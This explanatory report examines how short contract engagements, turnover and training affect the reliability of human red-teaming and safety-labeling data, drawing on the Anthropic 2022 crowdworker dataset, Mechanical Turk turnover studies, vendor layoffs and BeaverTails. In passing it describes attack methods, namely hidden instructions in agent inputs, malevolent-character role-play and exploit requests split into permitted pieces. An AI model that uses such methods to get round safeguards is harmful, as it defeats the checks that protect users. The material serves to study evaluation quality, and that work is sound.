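# Short-tenure contract labor and the reliability of human safety evaluation data

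## What is human safety evaluation data, and who produces it?

Human safety evaluation data is the record people create when they test an AI system for harmful behavior. Developers use it to compare models, help decide whether a model is ready for release, and train later models to avoid the failures testers found. The developers' own employees do some of this testing, and outsiders do much of the rest. These outsiders include crowdworkers who take small paid tasks online, contractors supplied by data-work companies, and invited specialists. Many of them work on only one project, and some for a single session.

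Human safety evaluators produce attacks and safety labels. An attack is one attempt, using one or more messages, to make a model misbehave. A safety label is a person's judgment of whether an output is harmful, or of which of two outputs is more harmful. A person may be inventive enough to write good attacks but poor at judging outputs, or the reverse. Mistakes also have different effects in the two tasks. An attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts has still found a flaw, while a labeler who gets one answer in ten wrong makes every statistic based on those labels less reliable.

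Tenure, or how long a person has done this kind of work, could therefore affect attacks and labels differently. A new labeler may not know where the developer draws the line between a rude answer and a harmful one. The labeler might learn this with practice, but might also become careless after doing the work for a long time. A new attacker knows few tricks that work, but may try things that experienced attackers gave up on. These effects are conjectures, and their size would have to be measured.

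### Red teaming and its measures

Red teaming is the usual name for deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find its failures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military exercises in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. Cybersecurity then adopted it for teams that break into computer systems to expose weak points. The term has a looser meaning in AI. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with testing what a model can do, and participants at its workshop on AI testing agreed that no best practices yet exist. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines the term more broadly still, as any structured exploration of a new system's risks, by people or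 by AI.

Unlike most data about human behavior, red-teaming data also would not exist without the test. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate such datasets, and stress that the people who build a dataset decide what counts as harm when they choose its prompts, categories and measures. A collection of attacks therefore reflects whom the developer recruited, what instructions those people got and how long they worked, and is not a sample from a natural population of attacks.

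The standard summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having produced a harmful output:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attacks

Attackers choose which attempts count toward an attack success rate, and labelers decide which of those attempts succeeded, so the rate can change while the model stays the same. The rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's description of the model's testing, includes results on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable to success rates for single attempts.

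Organizers can check a labeler's work more easily than an attacker's. They can add gold questions, which are tasks whose correct answers they already know, to a labeler's queue. The results give a rough estimate of how often the labeler is right, at least for outputs clear enough to have a right answer. Attacks have no correct answers to compare against. The closest check would be to give the attacker a model with a known flaw, but that would test only whether the attacker can find flaws of that kind.

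Where no answer key exists, researchers can still measure whether raters agree with one another. Fleiss's kappa does this for several raters who sort items into categories, with a correction for luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share who would agree if raters answered at random but gave each answer as often as they do overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, pairs would agree 54.5% of the time by chance (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they actually agree about 77% of the time. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, since raters who share a mistaken idea of harm will also agree.

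### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

In an early example, the AI developer Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. The workers' job was to get an AI assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 307 of them came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork.

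Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on five topics. After every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The same person therefore wrote the attack and labeled it. The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective. They used the workers' choices between replies to train a separate model that scored conversations for harmlessness, so careless choices could also affect the automated scores.

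The study compared four kinds of assistant at three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One kind was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. By the automated score, larger assistants of this kind were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

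About 15% of the workers, some 50 people, produced about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two tasks, or ten attacks, an hour. At that pace, most workers averaged under three hours on the job, and the prolific group averaged about 60, which would still count as new in most occupations.

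High output is not proof of skill either. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task, however long it took, and some of them used a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for a particular group that began with a given letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. Low-effort attacks may result from piece rates, short engagements or both, and this dataset offers no clean way to separate the two causes.

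The researchers tried to separate the workers' ability from the models' weakness. They fitted a linear mixed model, a regression in which each worker has an individual baseline, and included the size and type of the assistant, the platform, and a score for how harmful the worker's stated plan was. Some workers were far better than others at drawing out harmful replies, but the comparison between assistants came out the same after the adjustment.

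This is good evidence for the comparison, especially because the researchers had assigned workers to assistants at random. It is weaker evidence for an absolute figure such as the 35%, which might have been twice or half as large with different workers. The regression also gave each worker a single fixed baseline, so it can't show whether people improved with practice or tired after an hour. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the public data includes an ID for each worker but no time stamps.

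To check whether other people agreed with the attackers about how successful the attacks were, the researchers had three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 attacks. With the attacker's own rating included, Fleiss's kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no. Among the reviewers alone, it was at most 0.55. Some of the gain from reducing the scale probably comes from the standard formula, which treats a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 0 and a 4. The researchers describe the agreement as poor to fair.

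Anthropic recruited these reviewers through Upwork, paid them by the hour and kept in daily contact with them through a shared chat channel. They still disagreed so often that short engagements are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They had to judge how far the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad", which is very open to interpretation. Some attacks also asked for bomb-making instructions or a drug recipe, and the researchers did not know whether the reviewers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

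### Four ways to count tenure

"How long" someone has worked can mean several things, and a worker can be high on one measure and low on another. Calendar tenure is the time since the person started. The number of tasks completed measures practice, while the hours worked in one session affect fatigue. Workers may also bring experience from other projects, which a project's own records usually don't include. A worker with 620 attacks in Anthropic's data might have spread them over eight months in short sessions or done them all in two exhausting weeks. The task count would be the same, but there would be little reason to expect the same quality of work.

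The length of a red-teaming exercise is separate from the experience of its testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published red-teaming work by the testers' expertise, the duration, the number of people and whether they worked alone or in teams. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at a short event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that they ranged from professional red teamers and security consultants to children with no programming knowledge. They all had the same tenure at the event, so it was almost no indication of what each could do.

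### From developer to worker

Ganguli and colleagues dealt with their crowdworkers directly. Developers now often use a vendor instead, and Gillespie and colleagues describe growing efforts to move red teaming from employees to outside data-work companies, many of them overseas. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. One such vendor, Surge AI, advertises that its workers red team Anthropic's safety defenses.

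In a chain like this, the developer specifies what it wants, and the vendor finds, pays and replaces the workers. The vendor is therefore most likely to know how long each person stays. The developer may see little beyond the finished labels and transcripts, and the public sees even less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from a university center that grades AI companies on disclosure, found that Anthropic acknowledged using internal teams and several vendors but did not disclose which vendors, what instructions they received or what the workers earned. The report quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of its crowd workers, which is nearly word for word the same as the one in the September 2026 card.

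The kinds of tester differ mainly in how they find the work and why they stay. Crowdworkers choose tasks one at a time from an open marketplace and can leave after any task. Vendor contractors join a particular project on terms the vendor sets, and may bring habits and skills from an earlier client's project. Both groups label data as well as attack models.

Developers choose invited experts for their subject knowledge. OpenAI first lists the most likely threats, then picks people with matching backgrounds for what it calls a "campaign", a scoped effort to test one model or system. For GPT-4 in 2023, it brought in more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, which deals with abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues point out that such arrangements often compensate experts with credits, contacts or prestige. An expert with twenty years of experience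 in chemistry may have spent only a day red teaming.

Bounty hunters are paid according to what they find. In-house staff have secure jobs, know how the models work, and can carry lessons from one model to the next. In Anthropic's 2022 project, for example, staff testing informally discovered that asking an assistant to play a malevolent character could make it give harmful replies, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' released dataset. This is an anecdote rather than a controlled comparison, since the staff also knew far more about the models. Gillespie and colleagues observe that in-house staff may also have little training in languages, law or other cultures, and may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find.

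### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Recent system cards describe a mixture of all these arrangements, with more automation than in 2022. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, including one that used a language model to imitate a human red teamer. It also contracted outside firms. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to help reproduce known software exploits. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automated, but Anthropic reports only the combined total. Anthropic does not report how many people did the work at either firm or how experienced they were.

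Trajectory Labs' findings show how much a test's result can depend on how reviewers classify them. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks from 74 hours of work. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as the finding and patching of a flaw, which its rules permit. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that the rules also allowed. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. The same work could therefore count as 11 successes, four or none, depending on the standard, which was chosen by Anthropic, the developer of the product under test.

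Developers can also keep using human-written attacks after the people who wrote them have left. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to write the fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), but drew other test requests from human red teaming. The 1,810 attacks with hidden instructions came from the Gray Swan Arena, where people compete to break AI systems. Someone who took part for one afternoon may therefore supply a test that developers run on many successive models, and any weakness in that person's work carries over to each run.

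Bounties have grown too. Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers a live bug bounty as well as external red teaming. SecurityWeek reported that month that a bounty program for Claude Fable 5 had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. That total doesn't measure how long each person worked. Twenty people working 50 hours each and a thousand people working one hour each would both reach 1,000 hours, but only the first group would have had much time to learn how the model responds.

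## How long do contract evaluators stay, and why do they leave?

No AI developer or data-work vendor appears to publish how long its contract evaluators stay, and no survey or court filing seems to give an average. The limited public evidence is of two kinds. Researchers have carefully measured turnover on Mechanical Turk, but among people who mostly answered surveys and took part in psychology experiments between 2012 and 2017. Journalists have described contractors on current AI projects who lost their work suddenly, in one case after two days, but these accounts aren't a representative sample, since people who lose work abruptly are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than people who stay.

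Headcounts alone don't show how long contractors stay. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors every day. They could be the same people all year, or several hundred thousand people could each work for part of it. In a workforce of steady size, the average stay in weeks equals the number of people working divided by the number who join each week. With 30,000 people at work, the average stay would be 20 weeks if Mercor needed 1,500 recruits a week and five weeks if it needed 6,000.

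### Turnover on Mechanical Turk

Outsiders can't see when someone quits Mechanical Turk, because a worker who has left looks the same as one who is taking a break. Researchers have therefore borrowed capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, explain it with a tank of fish. Someone catches five fish, tags them and puts them back. The next day's catch is four fish, one of them tagged. If a quarter of all the fish have tags, and there are five tags, the tank holds about 20 fish. In general:

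N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here N is the population, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of individuals in both. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's ID is the tag, and a catch is everyone who does a researcher's tasks in a given period.

The formula assumes that nobody leaves between the catches. When people leave, some tagged workers are missing from the second catch, so the estimate of N is too high, and the error grows with the time between catches. Researchers can use that error to measure turnover. With three or more catches, they can also begin to distinguish workers who left from workers they missed, since someone who is absent in spring but back in summer had not left for good.

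Stewart and colleagues pooled the records of seven laboratories, for which 33,408 workers had completed 114,460 sessions between January 2012 and March 2015. They treated each quarter as one catch. On average, 74% of the workers in a laboratory's pool were still there a quarter later. If that rate stays constant, the share remaining after k quarters is 0.74ᵏ, which reaches one half when

k = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.74 ≈ 2.3

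That is about seven months, the half-life the researchers report.

In *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) estimated that workers stay nearly twice as long. From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a short survey every 15 minutes, paid five cents per response, and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. The survey drew 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, and 593 people answered in both months. Multiplying the two monthly counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated population of 13,410. When they repeated the calculation for many pairs of months, the estimate was higher for months further apart, as it would be if workers were leaving.

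They then assumed that a worker's chance of still being on the platform after t days is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of departure, and corrected the formula accordingly:

N = e^(−λt) × n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope λ, which they fitted by ordinary regression. The half-life, ln 2 ÷ λ, came to 404 days. At that rate, about 10% of the April workers would have left by June, and the population estimate for those two months would fall to about 12,100.

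The first estimate implies that 30% of the original workers would remain after a year, and the second implies 53%. The estimates may differ partly because they define leaving differently. A worker who stops doing psychology experiments but keeps transcribing receipts has left the laboratories' pool but is still on Mechanical Turk. Safety evaluation, like psychology experiments, is only one kind of task, so the seven-month figure is probably the closer analogy, although neither study covered safety evaluation.

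A vendor's count fits the faster estimate better. CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* reports that in each of the previous three years, more than half of the US workers who took tasks through its system were new to the platform. Stewart and colleagues estimated that each quarter, about 1,900 newcomers joined an average laboratory's pool of 7,300 workers. At that rate, the laboratory could reach about 14,900 different people in a year, 51% of them new.

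Both half-lives describe regular workers better than casual ones. Of the people Difallah and colleagues surveyed, 88% took part in less than a tenth of the monthly rounds. The researchers infer departures from the overlap between catches, and anyone who turns up in two catches is likely to be a frequent participant. If casual workers leave sooner, the half-life of the whole workforce is shorter than 404 days.

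Anthropic's 2022 dataset was just as lopsided, with a small minority of workers writing most of the attacks. The share of workers who leave can therefore differ a great deal from the share of the work they did. If the most prolific workers stay, experienced people will produce most of the data even when most of the workforce is new.

### Dropout within a project

Platform-wide turnover hardly affects a two-week red-teaming round, because even at the faster rate only about 5% of workers would leave in that time. People drop out of individual projects much more quickly. *A Culturally-Aware Tool for Crowdworkers* (2024) reports that 55 of the 126 people recruited on Toloka, another marketplace for small tasks, stayed for the full two weeks (44%). The paper describes this as typical of real-world experiments on such platforms.

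*Daily Turking* (2021) had better attendance. It asked 187 people recruited through Mechanical Turk for one measurement a day over 31 days. About 37% took part every day, and 68% took part on more than three-quarters of the days. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Toloka study's, because someone who misses a few days hasn't dropped out. The Toloka study also logged workers' clicks and keystrokes, which may have discouraged some people. Neither study involved safety work, but an organizer who needs the same people throughout a project should expect to lose many of them within weeks, even if there is plenty of work left.

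### Cuts at Scale AI, Mercor and Sama

On commercial projects, the vendor or its client often decides when the work stops. In September 2025 the data-labeling company Scale AI told a dozen contractors on its Red Team that their assignments were ending, according to Telecomlive's *‘Your assignment is terminated’*, which credits the story to Business Insider. Scale cited performance, which former workers disputed.

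This is the only one of the company's cuts known to have affected red teamers specifically, and what it implies for the data depends on its cause, which is disputed. If Scale removed its weakest testers, the average skill of the team rose. If it was cutting costs, the team may have just lost people who knew the work. Losing twelve people would also affect a team of 15 much more than a team of 200.

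Scale had been losing business since June, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, a client, was relying increasingly on other providers, including Mercor. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Scale laid off about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July. Its interim chief executive wrote that the company had expanded too quickly and that demand had shifted. In October, Scale dismissed another contractor team of more than a dozen people who worked on how chatbots write. *Scale AI fires an entire team months after Meta's $14.3-bn investment* (Paul, 2025) reports that Scale invited them to join Outlier, its gig-work platform.

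The most recent cut affected employees rather than contractors. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Business Insider report of December 3, 2026 that dozens had lost their jobs on the team that helps AI developers refine and evaluate models. These layoffs don't show how long contractors stay, but they could affect their work if the employees were the ones who knew what each client wanted and explained it to each new group of contractors.

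When a client changes vendors, the workers may follow. Jackson quotes Mercor's chief executive describing "a huge influx of demand" from customers leaving Scale. A contractor who moved from Scale to Mercor would look like a beginner in Mercor's records, despite any skills learned at Scale.

Mercor has ended projects abruptly too. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* describes the end of Musen, a project for Meta, in November 2025. Two people on the project said it had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, and several contractors said they had recently expected it to last until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but did not say which details it meant. After Musen ended, Mercor offered the contractors similar work for less money. Three workers said the new rate, $16 an hour, was particularly low, and one contractor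 wanted to boycott the offer but couldn't afford to.

The shortest engagement recorded here lasted two days. It appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an English-language feature about people whose new job is to teach AI to replace them, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Katya (a pseudonym) joined a Mercor project that several hundred people were already working on. Managers paused it two days after she started and cancelled it some days later. Another worker heard for five weeks that a paused project was about to restart. These people wrote and graded answers, and some had to find requests that a model would get wrong, which resembles red teaming but isn't aimed at harmful output.

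Evaluators can also lose their jobs because their vendor closes. In November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had sent creditors a letter saying it was winding down. Such a closure ends the engagement of every remaining worker, however well they did the job. A developer that later wants to know who labeled an old dataset, and how long they had been doing that work, might also have nobody left to ask.

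### A survey of US data workers

The broadest survey of this workforce in the United States comes from two organizations that campaign on its behalf, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. Their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, announced in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), draws on a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15. Participation was voluntary, and the introduction to the groups' *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed helping worker organizations build power as one goal. People with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common each problem is across the industry, though better evidence that the problems exist.

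Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

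The report's main findings do not include length of service, but long waits mean that calendar tenure can exaggerate practice.

Even a survey that asked about tenure could overrepresent people who stay a long time. Suppose a vendor hires 13 people every month, of whom 12 stay for one month and one stays for a year. After a year, the workforce on any given day would consist of 12 short-stayers and 12 long-stayers. A survey would find that half the workers are long-stayers, although they make up only one in 13 hires.

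### Why they leave

The same rate of turnover can improve a dataset or damage it, depending on who leaves. For example, if half of 100 labelers are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%, their average accuracy is 80%. If 40 of them leave at random when a project ends, the expected average stays at 80%. If the vendor dismisses 40 of the weaker labelers, the average rises to about 87%. If 40 of the stronger ones leave for better pay, it falls to about 73%.

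Departures at the end of a project are the closest to random, because people leave regardless of ability. They take with them their knowledge of that project's rules and of the model they tested. But those who join the next project may not be a random selection of them. When the next project pays less, as it did after Musen, people with better options are the most likely to decline.

How dismissals affect data quality depends largely on what the vendor checks. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs for using AI in their work to improve OpenAI's models. Removing such workers should increase the share of judgments made by humans, provided the vendor identifies them correctly. Other dismissals are unrelated to quality. The Nation (2025) reports that Kenyan contractors who identified violent and abusive content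 for OpenAI lost their jobs when they tried to organize.

Speed is a worse criterion for removing workers than honesty or accuracy, because it can drive out careful people and keep those who have found a shortcut. Nearly all the workers interviewed in the 凤凰网 feature said that demands rose during a project while time limits and pay fell, and that new recruits replaced anyone who couldn't keep up. One retail specialist saw her time limit for a task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write a question they couldn't answer, then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written.

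When tasks are scarce, the evaluators who stay tend to be those who can work at short notice. Katya's second project offered work in bursts, sometimes with half an hour's notice, and she began leaving meals when a notification arrived. People with another job or children to look after will often miss these bursts and may eventually stop checking. The vendor has not dismissed them and may still count them as part of its workforce.

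Other evaluators choose to leave. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* reported that contractors were increasingly leaving Scale's platform, and five current and former contractors told the outlet about lower pay, long unpaid onboarding sessions and less work. Pay cuts probably push out the people with the best alternatives first, and they may also be the most skilled. Some workers instead quit when they find that their accuracy is too low, which would raise the average accuracy of those who stay. Distress from harmful content may also drive out people who were good at the job.

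These reasons overlap, and a vendor's records may not distinguish them. The records would probably list a contractor who worked on Musen and turned down the $16 offer as someone whose project had ended, even though that person could have stayed but left because of the pay.

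## Do people label more accurately the longer they stay?

Losing an experienced labeler lowers accuracy only if experience had made that person better. Experience doesn't seem to improve accuracy on simple tasks. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers through about nine million image annotations. Workers who did many of them were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning.

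Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of an image, some wrote questions about an image and answered them, and others voted on whether such question-answer pairs were right, 50 pairs at a time. Of the three tasks, voting is the closest to safety labeling. The accuracy figures cover only people who completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work.

| Task | All workers | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
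|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy changed by about three percentage points, rising for some people and falling for others. Practice mainly made people faster. Checkers' time per answer fell by roughly 25%, from about 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

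Because accuracy was stable, the researchers could predict it early. For people who had written questions and answers for at least 200 tasks, they used each person's average on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points when they assumed everyone was average. Five tasks meant 70 question-answer pairs and about 20 minutes of work, so an organizer could make this estimate even for someone who stays for one session.

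Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks and then leveled off. On work like this, experience seems to stop mattering within minutes. A contractor who stays for two weeks would spend nearly all of that time past the learning stage, while a volunteer at a one-hour event might not.

### What happens when the bar is higher

Workers might also be consistent because they do just enough to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 people judge whether phrases such as "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of an image. Each task had 58 of these questions, three of them gold questions. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold questions they had answered correctly. If the rating fell below a set threshold, the researchers rejected the task unless the worker had answered all three of its gold questions correctly.

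The researchers randomly assigned people a minimum rating of 70% or 96%, and let half of them see the minimum and their own rating. The average rating was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and neither the minimum nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect. People who knew they could make eight mistakes in 30 and still meet the 70% minimum made fewer than two on average.

The required rating did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once their rating dropped below it. Where the visible requirement was 70%, almost everyone who fell below it kept working, and many climbed back above 96%.

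These departures may have raised the group's average accuracy, but how much is uncertain. The group with the visible 96% bar averaged 95.2% and the group with the visible 70% bar averaged 93.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A strict bar also drives out good workers by chance. With 30 gold questions, two mistakes lower the rating to 93.3%. Someone who is right 98% of the time would make at least two mistakes in about 12% of such sets, and someone who is right 95% of the time would do so in about 45%. Since the rating covers a moving window, people who keep working face this risk repeatedly. Some of the 200 who quit were probably as accurate as people who stayed.

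### From zebras to harmful answers

These results are good evidence about simple, stable tasks. Several features of the study make them weaker evidence about safety labels.

The most obvious limitation is the selection of workers. The analysis covers only people who did at least 100 tasks, who made up 25% of those who described images, 6% of those who wrote questions and 5% of those who checked answers. It compares their later work with their earlier work, so it can't show whether people who left after an hour were less accurate than people who stayed, which a developer who relies on short engagements would most want to know.

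The method could also hide some early learning. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's time on the task in percentages so that they could average people who did very different amounts of work. The most prolific 1% of those describing images completed an average of 5,455 tasks each, so the first hundredth of their time was more than three and a half hours of work.

Another difficulty is that an annotation counted as correct if at least two of three workers accepted it. This is a reasonable standard for images. When the researchers checked 1,000 annotations, they agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time, and when new workers voted on 15,000 annotations six months later, the majority decision was the same in 99.3% of cases.

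Whether a safety label is correct depends on the developer's policy, which most labelers may not know. Suppose the policy allows a frank answer about drug dosage, but two in three labelers are new and mark the answer as harmful. If accuracy is measured by agreement with the majority, a labeler who has learned the policy would appear to have become less accurate with experience.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when harmful outputs are rare. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of 100 posts, one of them hate speech. If one labeler finds it and the other marks everything as harmless, they agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0. The second labeler would also be 99% accurate despite missing the only hateful post. A labeler could therefore get worse at spotting harm over several months with little change in overall accuracy.

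Finally, safety work takes more learning than judging whether a zebra has stripes, which hardly anyone needs to practice. Hata and colleagues limit their findings to small labeling tasks and say they have not studied more complex work, such as editing an essay.

### Training on harder tasks

Research on harder tasks suggests that people can improve a good deal, but that instruction helps more than repetition. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that usually took several web searches to answer. They assigned workers in rotation to no training or to one of four kinds of short training, each with two practice questions, then gave everyone the same five test questions.

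| Training | Test answers correct | Starters who finished at least one test question | Average cost of training per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | $0.00 |
| Answering two extra questions | 54% | 25% | $2.43 |
| Answering two, then seeing an expert's solution | 51% | 26% | $2.44 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% | $1.00 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | $0.20 |

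Reading two expert solutions raised accuracy by 13 points, cost 20 cents, and caused almost nobody to quit. Practice alone raised accuracy by six points, which was not statistically significant. Even that figure may overstate the effect of practice, because three-quarters of the people in that group left before finishing a test question, and those who stayed may have been more able or more determined to begin with.

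The poor result for people who answered first and saw the solution afterwards is surprising, because many organizers use gold questions to train workers in this way. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that people looked only at what they had got wrong. They became less likely to stop at a halfway answer, a common mistake, but they didn't study the expert's method. If safety labelers do the same, telling them they missed a gold question will correct that mistake but teach them little about the rest of the policy.

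An organizer may not know enough to write expert solutions. In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues had workers check two solutions written by other workers, first a short one and then a long one. These workers did about as well as a new group that read expert solutions.

The gains are smaller for easier work. Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, tested training with 1,200 workers on four types of small task. Training improved performance by up to 5% and cut the time per task by up to 41%. Practice also affected speed more than accuracy in the image data.

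Examples don't always help either. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) asked workers to mark the words in a text that supported a given answer. A precise rule for what counted as important made workers agree more on some datasets, but showing them sample annotations did not. This may be because web search has a method that an example can demonstrate, whereas these workers needed a definition. Safety labeling probably needs both definitions and examples.

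According to *Working in Pairs* (2018), workers who could talk to a peer did significantly better work, but talking had limited effects on how well they later did the same type of task alone.

These findings are fairly encouraging for projects that use people briefly, as long as they train them. But an organizer who expects people to leave the same day has little financial reason to teach them well. Half an hour of instruction takes up a sixth of a three-hour engagement but less than 1% of a 60-hour one. In Anthropic's 2022 project, occasional workers averaged roughly three hours and prolific workers roughly 60.

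### BeaverTails and the redesigned task

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) provides the best-documented case of improvement in safety labeling. This Peking University dataset has safety labels for more than 330,000 question-answer pairs, and many of the questions came from attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written. The vendor AIJet Data supplied 70 full-time labelers, chosen from about 200 candidates. Each had to agree with the researchers on at least 90% of a test before getting a contract.

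Although the labelers had passed the test, the researchers rejected every batch of their work for the first two weeks. The researchers inspected at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

At first, the labelers judged whether an answer was safe and ranked it against other answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a factual mistake made an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then split the task in two. Labelers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers. Agreement in the quality checks rose by about 15%.

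The written guidelines include an example that shows why a newcomer might struggle. A model was asked what happened on January 6, 2021, and replied that Ukraine had held a presidential election. The guidelines class this answer as safe because the error does not concern safety, law or morality. A sensible person could easily label it unsafe, and being careful would not help them work out which label the researchers wanted.

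It is unclear how much of the improvement came from time on the job. Taking the middle of each range, agreement rose by about 25 points. Even if the 15% means percentage points, the redesign wouldn't explain about ten of them. Practice may explain some of that remainder, but the vendor also collected labelers' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost every day in April and May. The vendor's quality team reviewed each batch before the researchers saw it, so the reviewers may have become better at catching mistakes that the labelers still made.

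The rates also measure agreement with the researchers, who wrote the standard. In the final dataset, labelers agreed with each other about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only about 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

The BeaverTails case limits what a developer can conclude from the finding that five tasks predict a worker's later quality, because that prediction held for a task that stayed the same. Anyone who judged the BeaverTails labelers by their first two weeks would have seriously underestimated what the team could do with clearer questions. If a developer changes its policy halfway through a project, a labeler's earlier record may also be a poor guide to their later labels.

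### When a new labeler joins a team

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all agreed 62% of the time on whether a text was stigmatizing. In the next round, with a newcomer and two returning annotators, exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer's agreement with each returning annotator was barely above chance (0.08 and 0.11 on a scale similar to kappa).

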